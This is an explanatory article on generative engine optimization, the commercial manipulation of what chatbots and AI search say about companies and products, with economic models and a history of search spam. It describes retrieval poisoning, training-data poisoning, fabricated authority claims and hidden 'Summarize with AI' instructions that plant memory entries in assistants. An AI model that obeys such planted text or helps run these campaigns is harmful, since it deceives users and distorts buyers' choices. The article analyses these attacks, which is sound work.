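# Commercial manipulation of what AI systems say about companies, products and people

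## How AI systems form answers about companies, products and people, and who profits from changing them

Commercial manipulation of AI answers is work that a company does, or pays for, to change the answers that chatbots and AI search products give about a company, product or person. It grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), in which website owners change their pages, or the links to them, to rank higher in search results. People in the newer trade call it generative engine optimization (GEO), which means producing or changing content so that AI answers mention, cite or favour a chosen entity. GEO can be honest, as when a manufacturer corrects the battery life on its own product page, or deceptive, as when a manufacturer invents a clinical trial.

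The answers come from a large language model, a program that learned to write by training on an enormous amount of text. The model can draw on what it retained from training (model memory) and on web pages that the product fetches while preparing the answer (retrieval). Anyone who wants to change the answer has to influence one or the other.

### One question, followed through a search

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, does not search for every question, but it appears to search more often for commercial ones, such as which blood-pressure monitor to buy for home use. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 80 prompts from real users and found that ChatGPT ran searches for 18 of the 23 commercial prompts (78.3%) but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. The sample is small and Tannenbaum works for Aiso, a vendor in the GEO trade, so the direction of the difference is more reliable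 than the exact rates.

When ChatGPT does search the web, it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, looks at the first results, and may then send more specific queries, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. It can also use facts it has saved about the user, so if a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan ones. Google calls its own version of this rewriting "query fan-out". The monitor question might become separate searches about accuracy, cuff sizes and this year's best models.

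Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet service to small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini (Google's chatbot) through the companies' developer interfaces. ChatGPT's model split each question into about four search queries. It kept 43% of the question's words, added the current year to 23% of its queries, and added a brand that the user had not named to 28%. On average it consulted 26 pages and cited 3. It chose mostly by the system's own ranking, citing 43.8% of the pages in first place and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. All 22,315 web addresses it cited came from its own searches, so a page that the search misses has no chance of being cited.

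The model then reads the surviving text and writes the answer. Another buyer with the same question may get an answer from quite different pages, because the model rewrites the question into new search queries each time. In Chen and Koudas's tests of small models, the queries from two runs on the same day overlapped by 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. The consumer versions of these products may behave somewhat differently.

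### The same question from memory

Without a search, the model can only name monitors it learned about in training, so it cannot name one released after its training data ends. The buyer also gets no links to check.

This happens even when search is available. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to recommend a brand in 42 categories and then to pick one. The model could have searched the web but never did. This is hard to reconcile with Tannenbaum's 78.3%, though the two used different models and Parikh's questions were very short. A shopping question may not trigger a search.

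Memory also affects answers when the model searches. In Chen and Koudas's data, when ChatGPT mentioned a brand that wasn't in the question, 46% of the time none of the pages it cited named that brand. Memory also affects what the model searches for. When the model would have recommended a brand without searching, it included a brand in its queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise.

Tannenbaum sets out the two routes as an identity in probability. Let *M* mean that the answer mentions the brand, *F* that the system searches, and *E* that the search turns up evidence supporting the brand. A bar means "not". Then

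$$P(M)=P(\bar F)\,P(M\mid \bar F)+P(F)\,\big[P(E\mid F)\,P(M\mid E,F)+P(\bar E\mid F)\,P(M\mid \bar E,F)\big]$$

This breakdown assumes nothing about how the model works, but it separates the things a manipulator might try to change. A planted web page can raise the chance that a search finds something about the brand, and the chance that the model then mentions it. The page doesn't affect answers given without a search unless a later model trains on it. Text in the training data can raise the mention rate (the share of answers that name the brand) when there is no search or the search finds nothing. It may also lead the model to include the brand in its queries, making the search more likely to find something about it.

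In Aiso's client data, GPT models mentioned a brand in 2.8% of answers when neither the brand nor its website appeared in the visible search trail. The rate was 49.0% when the answer cited the brand's own site but the model had not searched for the brand by name. These are correlations from a vendor, and already prominent brands will tend to be both cited and mentioned more often.

### Where an outsider can intervene

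Outsiders can influence an AI system's answer at five points. Most of the timings below are estimates based on how the systems work, because few people have measured them.

| Point of intervention | What the outsider changes | When it takes effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page | A company's own site, or another page it controls | Once the search system has fetched the new version | While the page stays up and searches keep returning it |
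| The ranking | Links and other signals that decide which pages a search returns | Usually gradually, as the signals build up | Until rivals overtake the page or the ranking system changes |
| The text the model reads | Wording, or a hidden instruction, in a passage that the search brings in | In the next answer that uses the passage | For that answer, and again whenever the passage comes back |
| Saved memory | The notes that an assistant keeps about one user | At once | Until someone deletes the entry |
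| Training data | Text that developers collect to train models | When a developer releases a model trained on it | For the life of that model, and perhaps its successors |

Sellers promise quick results from new pages. *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古廿, 2026), an article on China's GEO trade, reports that some offer results within seven days. One removal company spent almost a month opening accounts and posting articles as a seller instructed, but its ranking and exposure stayed at zero.

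Gains in visibility can also fade. Chen and Koudas divided 90 days of answers into two-week windows and compared how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website. Within a window, roughly two thirds of the variation was repeatable. Two weeks later, 40% of it still held, and ten weeks later, 14% did. A company that wants to stay in the answers probably has to keep working at it, which benefits firms that sell this work by subscription.

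Outsiders can add text for the model to read on pages they don't own, because user-generated content such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles is open to ordinary account holders. Planting misleading text where an AI system will retrieve it is called retrieval poisoning. The order of the passages can also affect which sources a model cites. When Chen and Koudas shuffled eight real sources, ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers if it came first and 43% if it came last, while Gemini's model showed no such effect.

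Unlike the other routes, saved memory changes answers for one person only. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one gives the reader a summary, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, though the count does not show how many worked. If one does work, the saved entry can affect later conversations on unrelated subjects (Help Net Security, *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*), and the user may never notice it.

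Training-data poisoning means planting text so that a model later trained on it gives the answers the planter wants. It is the slowest of the five methods and the hardest to aim. It works only if the developer collects the text, and later stages of training can shift the model's preferences for largely unrelated reasons. Parikh followed three open models through training, comparing the brand that models usually name in a category with the one they usually recommend. The choice moved towards the recommended brand by 11 to 24 percentage points during preference optimization, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Parikh searched 260,000 of these pairs for one of the models, looking for relevant requests, and found the recommended brand only four times. He suspects that the models that judge the answers pass on their own preferences. If he is right, text that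 makes a brand familiar to a model may not lead the model to recommend it.

### What counts as a belief

A "model belief" is a claim about an entity that a model's answers reliably state or assume across many wordings of a question. The term doesn't imply consciousness. To measure a model belief, a researcher picks a claim, such as "this monitor is accurate", writes many questions that bear on it, asks each one several times, and calculates the share of answers that state or assume the claim. The result reflects the model's memory if search is off, and both the model and the current web if search is on.

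The many wordings are necessary because small changes in a question can change the answer substantially. Parikh asked 102 models about the same 42 categories. The models mostly said Nike when asked to name a running-shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. The most common answers to these two kinds of question differed in 26 of the categories. *Brand Recall and Category Accuracy in Language Models* (2026), an audit of 1,000 business-software brands, found that whether a model names a brand is separate from whether it puts the brand in the right category. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found that six models often left large, established brands out of their recommendations, even though their answers to more specific questions showed that they had information about those brands. So a GEO firm that reports a higher mention rate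 has not shown that models now describe its client correctly or more favourably.

AI answers about obscure entities are easier to change than answers about famous ones, mainly because there is less existing information to displace. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that models recall entities in proportion to how often they appear in training text, and recall rare ones poorly. Chen and Koudas compared large internet providers with small vendors of business software. The odds that ChatGPT's answer named a small vendor were about 40 times as high when a cited third-party page named it. For the large providers, they were about 4 times as high. When the model ranked the small vendors from memory, repeated rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.36 (1 means identical order, 0 no relation). Searching raised it to 0.59. Whoever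 wrote the few pages that a search can find about a little-known company therefore has a large influence on the answer. In the extreme case, the entity does not exist. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions an invented deodorant brand that ChatGPT recommended over real products.

A brand that is easy to redefine may still not be easy to recommend. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials. But an invented brand won half the time once its rating was about 0.075 stars higher, so fame worked as a tiebreaker in that setting.

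A well-known name can also lower a product's ranking. When Chen and Koudas revealed the brand names on otherwise unchanged product profiles, the cable provider Spectrum reached ChatGPT's top three 33 percentage points less often, while Google Fiber reached it 12 points more often. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that product names affected a page's rank mostly where models could recognize the brand even after every name was replaced, though the effect was only about a quarter of a position.

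### Three aims

Most clients want promotion, which means being included in the AI system's answer. Others want to discredit a rival or make their own bad record harder to find. Hiding a bad record is part of the older business of reputation management, in which clients pay to change what people find when they look up a name.

Promoting a client requires only that the model mention it, and the client can publish as much about itself as it likes. Discrediting a rival requires the model to associate a damaging claim with a particular name, which may take little material. The Deccan Herald reported in early 2026 that a single negative post on a message board such as Reddit or Quora, even one from years ago, can have an outsize effect, though it gave no measurement.

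Burying a bad story looks harder in AI search than it was in ordinary search, at least when the buyer asks about it directly. A reputation firm could once push the story down to the second page of results, where few people would look. If a buyer asks whether a monitor has a history of recalls, an AI search product can search for exactly that and read dozens of pages for the answer. Athenahealth, a US healthcare software company, had a milder version of this problem. Its marketing chief, Stacy Simpson, said that chatbots would repeat things that were "wrong 10 years ago", and the company cleared old material from its website and social media accounts. But when the buyer asks only for a good monitor, nothing prompts a search for recalls, and a large number of favourable pages may be enough to keep them out of the answer.

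### Honest and deceptive GEO

Most cases can be classified by whether the claim is true and whether readers can tell who is behind it. A blood pressure monitor maker that gets a wrong cuff size fixed on a retailer's page is correcting an error. If it publishes a page that leads with its best accuracy result, it is writing persuasive but true marketing. If it secretly pays a reviewer, or has an employee praise the monitor on Reddit under a neutral username, that is undisclosed promotion, even if every word is accurate. If it cites a trial that never took place, that is fabrication.

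古廿 describes a crude fabrication in which a GEO provider published articles celebrating the tenth anniversary of a logistics company founded in 2024. Fabrication can work. In Chu and Hou's experiments, claims of authority, including made-up clinical evidence, got an invented brand ahead of the real one in 73.3% of trials, even though the two had identical specifications. Sales pressure such as "limited stock" did so in only about a tenth of trials.

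Google draws the line somewhat differently. Its guidance for website owners says that making separate pages for every possible variation of a search, "primarily to manipulate rankings or generative AI responses", breaks its spam policy. The rule depends on why the pages were made, regardless of whether they are true. The same guidance discourages "inauthentic" mentions on other sites, but the reason it gives is that they are less useful than they seem.

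Athenahealth's case is harder to judge. After finding that chatbots lacked information about some of its products, the company spent six months publishing 250,000 words of what Simpson called "highly targeted, highly calibrated content" for them to draw on. She says that relevant answers are now more likely to cite the company than they were a year earlier. Nothing in the account suggests that the material was false, and if it appeared under the company's own name, it passes both tests. It may still break Google's rule, depending on whether the pages were useful to human readers, which is hard to judge from outside. That much material from one interested party can also crowd out the few independent pages on a narrow subject. The campaign is best seen as honest GEO as long as the claims are true and signed, even though it makes answers less independent.

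### Who profits, and how much

The businesses named in AI answers stand to gain most, and how much they gain depends on how many buyers consult AI before choosing. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) cites a survey by the marketing vendor Impact in which 69% of US consumers planned to use AI in their holiday shopping. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of shoppers used AI to choose that day, but AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150, so for now AI influences what people choose while people still do the buying. EMARKETER's *Marketbridge and Meltwater team up for B2B GEO services* (2026) cites a July 2025 survey by the software vendor Responsive, in which 32% of business buyers used AI chatbots to discover new suppliers, compared with 33% each for web search and peer recommendations.

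Most of the traffic figures come from Adobe, which sells analytics software to retailers. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits from AI tools to US retail sites on Cyber Monday were 91% higher than on the same day in 2025. *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) cites Adobe's estimates that each such visit brings in 83% more revenue than other visits, and that in September 2026 these visits were 90% more likely to end in a purchase. The growth rate doesn't show what share of all visits come from AI tools. The conversion figures also somewhat overstate AI's effect, because people who click through from an answer may have already made up their minds. The visit counts, however, are too low as a measure of AI's influence. *Visits from AI tools to US shops more than doubled* (GeekRadar, 2026) notes that a retailer sees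 nothing of the conversation until the shopper follows a link, so someone who reads about a monitor in ChatGPT and buys it at a pharmacy is not counted.

The GEO firms profit whether or not their clients do. Reliable totals for GEO spending are lacking, so investment serves as a rough guide to the size of the industry. Profound, which sells brands visibility in AI answers, raised $180 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $1.8 billion, nearly double its February valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation*). Its smaller competitor Peec AI was reportedly raising money in June at a valuation of $200 million, twice its valuation eight months earlier (Dina, 2026, *Peec AI doubles its valuation to $200M on GEO bet*). A newer entrant, geoSurge, raised $12 million in July for a method it calls "Corpus Engineering" (Everything-PR, 2026, *geoSurge*). These valuations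 reflect investors' hopes and are not evidence that the services work.

The offers vary widely. Peec AI's plans start at 95 dollars a month and Profound quotes a price for each large client, according to Everything-PR's *Profound vs Peec AI* (2026). Evertune, another firm, told the Deccan Herald that it had more than 200 clients, each putting an average of a million questions a month to chatbots to check their answers. One client, a luxury fashion brand, went from publishing five pieces of content a month to about 100. In China, 古廿 found packages from 9.9 yuan to several thousand, some with a guaranteed place in an AI system's top three. Such a guarantee is hard to take seriously because the same question can produce different answers an hour apart. 古廿 sorts the services into monitoring, improving a client's content, and "black-hat" work such as fake questions and answers, invented reviews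 and made-up expert endorsements.

AI companies also have a stake. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing labeled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers, and it states that advertising does not affect the answers. Chu and Hou argue that a place in the answer can be worth more to a brand than the advertisement below it. If so, brands will still have an incentive to manipulate answers even when they can buy advertisements.

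## Economic models of when manipulation pays

A company has a reason to pay for a changed AI answer when it expects the extra sales to be worth more than the work and the risk. For one piece of planted text, a rough estimate is

$$\text{expected profit}=\frac{N\,d\,k\,v}{h}-c-L$$

*N* is the number of relevant questions users ask each month, *d* is the added chance that an answer mentions the product, *k* is the share of those users who then buy, and *v* is the profit per sale. The text has a chance *h* of disappearing each month. The campaign costs *c*, and the expected penalty *L* is the chance of detection times the resulting loss.

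Suppose, for illustration, that users ask 1,000 questions a month, *d* is 0.3, *k* is 0.02 and each sale earns $50. The text then brings 300 extra mentions and 6 sales a month, worth $300. If *h* is 0.5, the text lasts two months on average (1/*h*) and earns $600 before costs.

Of these numbers, *d* is the hardest to estimate. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,985 accounts in a Chinese network that publishes paid articles, and asked nine AI assistants the buyer questions behind those articles. Answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. The gap probably overstates *d*, because some clients also attract genuine coverage.

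Publishing more text did not seem to get clients named more often, either across 14 clients with long campaigns or in a separate probe of 40 clients. The product category mattered far more. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories and at most 17% of the time in four. A seller who promises results in proportion to the number of articles is probably overpromising.

### Why removal and penalties fall short

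Text that disappears after a month still brings in $300. If the campaign costs $14, about the price of one real purchase, platforms would have to remove the text within about 1.4 days on average (14/300 of a month) for the campaign to lose money.

The buyer can also replace text that is removed. At a removal rate of *h* per month and a cost of $14 per replacement, someone who replaces text immediately earns 300 − 14*h* dollars a month. Doubling the removal rate from 0.5 to 1 therefore cuts monthly income only from $293 to $286. If each replacement cost $250, the same doubling would cut it from $175 to $50, so removal deters much more when new text is expensive to place. However cheap the text is, it earns nothing if it is removed before search systems pick it up. Copies make such fast removal difficult. Tang and colleagues found 1,394 cases in which an article on one platform reappeared under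 the same title on another, about half of them within an hour.

Penalties on accounts have a different weakness, which is that the operator can't lose more than the account is worth. In the network's branch on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform that also hosts articles, the median account had 9 followers, and 68% of the core accounts published a paid article as their first post. A ban therefore costs the operator little more than the price of a new account. After a national broadcast exposed the trade in March 2026, the number of accounts publishing paid articles each month did not fall, although many changed their title style.

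A penalty that reached the client could make the campaign unprofitable. With a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in business, *L* is $1,000, more than the $600 the campaign earns. But someone would have to prove who paid for the campaign. If platforms instead punished whichever company the text praised, a rival could plant clumsy praise to get that company punished.

### The race among rivals

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but *d* shrinks when rivals use the same tactic. Chu and Hou measured this in their skincare experiments. They added authority claims to a growing number of the nine invented brands competing with the real one, and asked for a single recommendation.

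| Invented brands making the claim | Share of recommendations won by the real brand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 19.8% |
| 3 | 55.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% |
| 9 | 93.8% |

The first brand to make the claim gained 0.802 of the recommendations. When all nine made it, each gained about 0.007. Using those figures as *d* in the example above gives $802 a month for the lone manipulator and $7 a month for each of the nine. Over two months, each of the nine would gain $14, which only just covers the cheap campaign.

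A brand does no better by dropping the claim. In 1,414 trials where some invented brands made the claim and others did not, the models never recommended an invented brand that did not make it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each brand gains by making the claim whatever the others do, but nearly all of the gain disappears when they all make it. Whoever sells the claims then collects nine fees, and the famous brand regains most of its lead without doing anything.

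The experiment may overstate how futile the race is, because every challenger used the same kind of claim about the same product. Real companies would look for a claim that their rivals can't copy. Still, *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) cites earlier research in which gains also fell when several documents were rewritten with the same strategies.

Economists had described a similar race in ordinary search. Berman and Katona (2010), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Rankings*, showed that SEO is equivalent to an all-pay auction with noise and headstarts. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays but only the winner gets the prize. In the textbook case, with identical bidders and no noise, the bidders together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth, so their expected profit is zero. A headstart, such as an established reputation, can discourage rivals from bidding and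 leave its owner some profit.

The race may also never settle. Moshe Tennenholtz, Oren Kurland and their colleagues have long studied publishers who rewrite their pages to rank higher, and Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, extend that work to AI answers. Each document is a point in space, and publisher *i* receives

$$u_i=r_i-\lambda_i\,d(x_i,x_i^0)$$

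where *r* is its share of the credit in the answer and the second term is the cost of moving away from what it originally wanted to write. The AI system's answer is a blend of the documents nearest to the question and the model's own memory. In the older ranking games publishers aimed at a fixed query, but here each rewrite also moves the answer that everyone is aiming at.

If the closest document gets all the credit, some of these games have no stable outcome. A rival can take all the credit from the leader with a small rewrite, and once the rival gives up, the leader has a reason to move back towards its original text, which gives the rival another chance. Sharing the credit more smoothly usually led to stability in simulations, though only a narrow family of linear rules guaranteed it. Stability did not always leave users and publishers better off. The model is of limited use for studying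 manipulation because it measures users' benefit by relevance, so a fabricated clinical trial on exactly the right subject would count as a good source.

### Whether rivals can hold back

Companies that meet in the same market year after year might avoid the race by tacit agreement. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, works out when that would be rational. Two equal sellers share a market worth 1 in each period. An attack on the AI system costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a seller whose attack alone succeeds takes the whole market. If both succeed, they share a market that has shrunk to β, because poor answers drive users away. One seller's expected payoffs are:

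| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 1/2 | (1 − *p*)/2 |
| **Attack** | (1 + *p*)/2 − *c* | 1/2 − (1 − β)*p*²/2 − *c* |

Suppose each seller responds to an attack by attacking forever. Holding back is then worthwhile only if δ, the present value of a dollar earned next period, satisfies

$$\delta\ \ge\ \delta^*=\frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}$$

More expensive attacks lower this threshold, which makes restraint easier. With *c* at 0.05 and β at 0.4, the threshold is 0.45 when the success rate *p* is 0.2, 0.62 when it is 0.5, and 0.58 when it is 0.9. A defence that cuts the success rate from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore makes restraint slightly harder, because the sellers would do each other less damage if both attacked. Cutting it to 0.2 makes restraint easier.

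Hu also argues that a cap on the success rate can be futile, since an attacker may already prefer a rate below the cap. This result is less secure because it assumes that both sellers always have the same success rate, so a seller who chooses a weaker attack also weakens the rival's retaliation. If the rival's rate is fixed and all attacks cost the same, a stronger attack always pays more, and any cap below the current rate reduces the gain.

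The bigger difficulty appears with realistic numbers. For attacks through outside web pages, Hu takes a success rate of at most about 25% from *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025), and the lowest attack cost he cites is $15. In a market worth $10,000 a period, with β still at 0.4, the threshold is about 0.86. If a period is a month, almost any company that expects to stay in business is patient enough, so rivals should mostly refrain from attacking each other. The 466,357 paid articles that Tang and colleagues attribute to a single network suggest that many do not.

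The most likely reason is that Hu assumes each seller sees what the other has done, which he acknowledges is the best case for cooperation. One bicycle brand's campaign ran through 188 accounts. A rival would notice only that AI answers had started to favour that brand, and could not easily tell whether the cause was planted content or genuine popularity. New sellers can also enter the market with no future cooperation to lose.

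### When manipulation helps buyers

In some older models, manipulation can leave buyers better informed. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) considers companies that post costly anonymous praise of their own products. The forum becomes more informative if better companies post more, because the praise widens the apparent gap between good and bad products, and less informative if worse companies post more, because the gap narrows.

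The result depends on whether makers of good or bad products have the stronger incentive to manipulate, and models differ on this. In Mayzlin (2006), *Promotional Chat on the Internet*, companies spend more on promoting their inferior products, which is the harmful case. Good products get honest praise without promotion, so the makers of bad ones gain more by inventing it. But a company with a good product can expect repeat customers, so it may value each new customer more.

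Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, give exact conditions for search. Two websites of high or low quality compete for one unpaid link, and the search engine ranks them by the score

$$s_i=q_i+\alpha e_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where *q* is the site's true quality, *e* its SEO effort, α the effectiveness of that effort, and ε the search engine's measurement error. The effort does nothing for the page itself. Without advertising, a moderate amount of SEO improves the ranking if the better site also earns more per visitor, because the better site then outspends the worse one and corrects some of the search engine's errors. If the worse site earns more per visitor, as a scam might, SEO makes the ranking worse.

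Once there is a sponsored link that both sites can afford, SEO improves the ranking regardless of which site earns more. A visitor who lands on the poor site recognizes it as poor, goes back and clicks the other link, so the poor site gains nothing from the top position and stops paying for it. The good site still benefits from the unpaid link, because otherwise it has to buy the sponsored one. For example, suppose the quality gap is 0.5, the range of the error is 1 and the minimum price of an ad is 1. When the sites differ in quality, the better one gets the unpaid link 87.5% of the time without SEO and 92% of the time when α is 0.5.

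This favorable result probably does not carry over to AI answers, because it requires buyers who can judge quality by visiting a site and can easily keep looking. A person can't tell from a website whether a blood pressure monitor is accurate, and many people use a chatbot to avoid looking at several sites.

CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* summarizes a 2026 model of GEO by Liao Chenxi, Tony Ke and Xu Xiaoyan. In the model, companies create favourable text to get an AI system's attention, and buyers then check the product elsewhere. Banning such text can backfire if the weaker products are still decent, because the ban also hides good products that nobody has written about yet. If the weaker products are very poor, allowing the text harms buyers. Here too, the case for allowing it would fail if buyers skipped the checking.

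The same link between quality and manipulation makes it harder for the AI company to penalize manipulation. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) models a platform that chooses how heavily to penalize pages that look optimized. The best penalty falls as the correlation between optimization and quality rises, and above a certain correlation it is zero, because penalizing optimized pages would remove too many good ones. In the paper's simulation, a supplier rewrote shopping pages over five rounds against a model given a standard warning, and the pages gradually filled with unsupported claims.

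The proposed remedy is to reward checkable facts as well as penalize suspicious wording, so that honest improvement becomes the profitable choice. It beat the best alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points on a combined score for defence and usefulness. However, a fact counts as checkable if the page's earlier version supports it, so a company that lied from the beginning would still get the reward.

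### Advertising in the answers

Companies can now also reach people who use AI by buying advertisements. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports that ads appear in ChatGPT, in Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary search results) and in Google's AI Mode (a conversational search). ChatGPT shows ads on its free and low-cost plans, according to *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

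Rijo (2026), in *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries*, reports that ads appeared on 4.47% of US ChatGPT queries, with one ad per answer, and were launching in Europe in August without personalized targeting. *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), from the marketing blog KampaignLab, reports a much higher share for commercial queries, at 25.94% for ChatGPT and 29.45% for AI Mode.

Paid placement could draw money away from covert manipulation, since it offers a legal and predictable way to be seen. But in Berman and Katona's 2013 model, higher ad prices also make unpaid visibility more valuable. Winning the unpaid link is worth exactly what the good site would otherwise pay for the ad, so the site spends more on SEO when the search engine raises its minimum price. Raising the minimum past a certain point reduces the search engine's own revenue. Each ChatGPT answer has only one ad,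 so every company that loses the auction also still has a reason to try GEO.

KampaignLab reports that 88% of advertisers were not cited in the answer beside their ad. Perhaps they bought ads because they could not get into the answer, which would make ads a substitute for manipulation. But they may be paying for both and getting only the ad, and a single snapshot can't distinguish these explanations. Advertising seems more likely to increase manipulation than to replace it, as long as ads stay outside the answer and planted text stays cheap. But advertising also gives AI companies a financial reason to fight manipulation, because a brand that gets into the answer for $14 may not buy an ad.

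That could change if companies sold influence over the answer itself. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes auctioning adjustments to a model's internal activations so that the sponsored product appears naturally in the text. Such ads would compete directly with GEO, but readers would find it harder to tell which recommendations were paid for. However, *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), which models a single AI platform selling both subscriptions and ads, finds that capping advertising also cuts the revenue that can make a better service profitable.

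### Predictions that data could refute

Most of these models have not faced data from AI search, but they make predictions specific enough to fail.

| Prediction | Model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster removal barely reduces cheap campaigns, while dearer accounts reduce them a lot | Profit formula | Campaigns fall in line with removal speed while the price of accounts stays the same |
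| A newcomer gains less from GEO in categories where many rivals already use it | Chu and Hou | Newcomers gain as much in crowded categories as in empty ones |
| Rivals hold back more often where there are few of them and each can see what the others do | Hu | Manipulation is as common between two well-known rivals as among many anonymous sellers |
| Companies promote their inferior products more heavily | Mayzlin | Products that do better in independent tests have more planted praise |
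| GEO spending rises when ads in the same category become more expensive | Berman and Katona | Spending stays flat or falls as ad prices rise |
| Publishers keep rewriting their pages where one source takes all the credit | Dekel and colleagues | Pages settle down just as quickly under winner-takes-all citation |

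## Thirty years of manipulated search rankings

The contest in these models has run in ordinary search since the mid-1990s. A search engine can't test a blood pressure monitor, so it ranks pages by signals that usually accompany a good page, such as the words on it or the links that lead to it. Each signal worked until it became worth faking. Search engines then discounted the signal or penalized those who faked it, and people who sold rankings moved on to signals that still raised a page's ranking.

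| Signal | How people abused it | Main countermeasures | What became more valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | Keyword stuffing and hidden text | Ranking by links, penalties for stuffed pages | Links |
| Links from other pages | Link farms and bought links | Trust scores, Penguin (2012) | Links from trusted sites |
| Links in open comment boxes | Comment spam | The nofollow tag (2005) | Sites without the tag |
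| The page that the crawler receives | Cloaking | Removal, detection from page addresses | Hacked legitimate sites |
| Text that matches popular searches | Content farms, later AI-written pages | Panda (2011), the rule on mass-produced pages (2024) | Space on trusted sites |
| The reputation of a domain | Rented sections and expired domains | Two further rules (2024) | Paid material that looks like the host's own |

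The last column is partly inference, because search engines publish few details of their defences and sellers of rankings have little reason to publish their methods.

### From words to links

Early search engines relied heavily on the words in a page, so site owners added more words. By May 1996 the press was calling this "spamdexing". *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) gives the example of a pornography site that adds thousands of unrelated keywords to its home page in text that visitors can't see, so people searching for something else land on it. Other spammers put product names into web addresses, because many engines gave extra weight to words there. Search companies employed specialists to find and remove such pages, which was slow and expensive.

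Links looked harder to fake, since they usually come from other people's pages. PageRank, the link-based score on which Google built its search engine, gives page *p* the score

$$r(p)=\alpha\sum_{q\to p}\frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)}+\frac{1-\alpha}{N}$$

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and ω(*q*) is the number of links on *q*. *N* is the number of pages on the web, and α is a damping factor, usually 0.85. Each page therefore divides 85% of its score among the pages it links to. Every page also receives the same small starting amount, even if no other page links to it.

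That starting amount is what a link farm exploits. Call it *u*, which equals 0.15/*N*. A page without incoming links scores exactly *u*. Now suppose a spammer creates 1,000 such pages and gives each a single link to one target. Each passes on 0.85*u*, so

$$r(\text{target})=u+1000\times0.85\,u=851\,u$$

The target scores 851 times as much as an unlinked page, although no outsider has linked to it or to the 1,000 pages that link to it. If the target links back to all 1,000, some of its score returns to it, and the multiple rises to about 3,067. The score grows in proportion to the number of pages, which cost almost nothing to make.

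TrustRank, the method that Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, changes only the starting amounts. An expert checks a small set of pages by hand, and the good ones, called seeds, share the whole starting amount. Every other page starts with nothing:

$$t(p)=\alpha\sum_{q\to p}\frac{t(q)}{\omega(q)}+(1-\alpha)\,d(p)$$

Here *d*(*p*) is zero unless *p* is a seed. None of the 1,000 farm pages is a seed or has incoming links, so each scores zero. The target receives 1,000 × 0.85 × 0 = 0, and the result would be the same with a million farm pages.

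The farm becomes useful again only if it or the target receives some trust from outside. If a trusted page links to the target and passes on an amount *x*, and the target and its farm link to each other, the target's score settles at *x*/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6*x*, however large the farm is. Under TrustRank, a spammer therefore gains far more from one link on a trusted site than from adding pages to the farm.

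### The test on AltaVista's index

Gyöngyi and colleagues tried the method on everything the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They grouped several billion pages into 31,003,946 sites and looked for seeds from which links led to much of the rest of the web. Many of the top candidates were spam, because spammers had copied an entire public web directory to make their sites look like useful starting points. The researchers kept only candidates listed in a major directory, inspected 1,250 of them by hand and chose 178, each run by an identifiable body such as a government agency, a university or a company.

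To measure TrustRank's effect, the researchers sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total score, and drew 50 sites from each group. They classified 748 of the 1,000 sites and found that 135 of those were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the classified sites in the second-highest PageRank group and half of those in the ninth and tenth. The top five TrustRank groups, each the same size as the corresponding PageRank group, contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group ranked seven groups lower under TrustRank, on average.

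TrustRank was much less useful further down its ranking. In its eleventh group, 31% of the classified sites were spam. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so they all scored zero, whether they were spam or the honest site of a new company.

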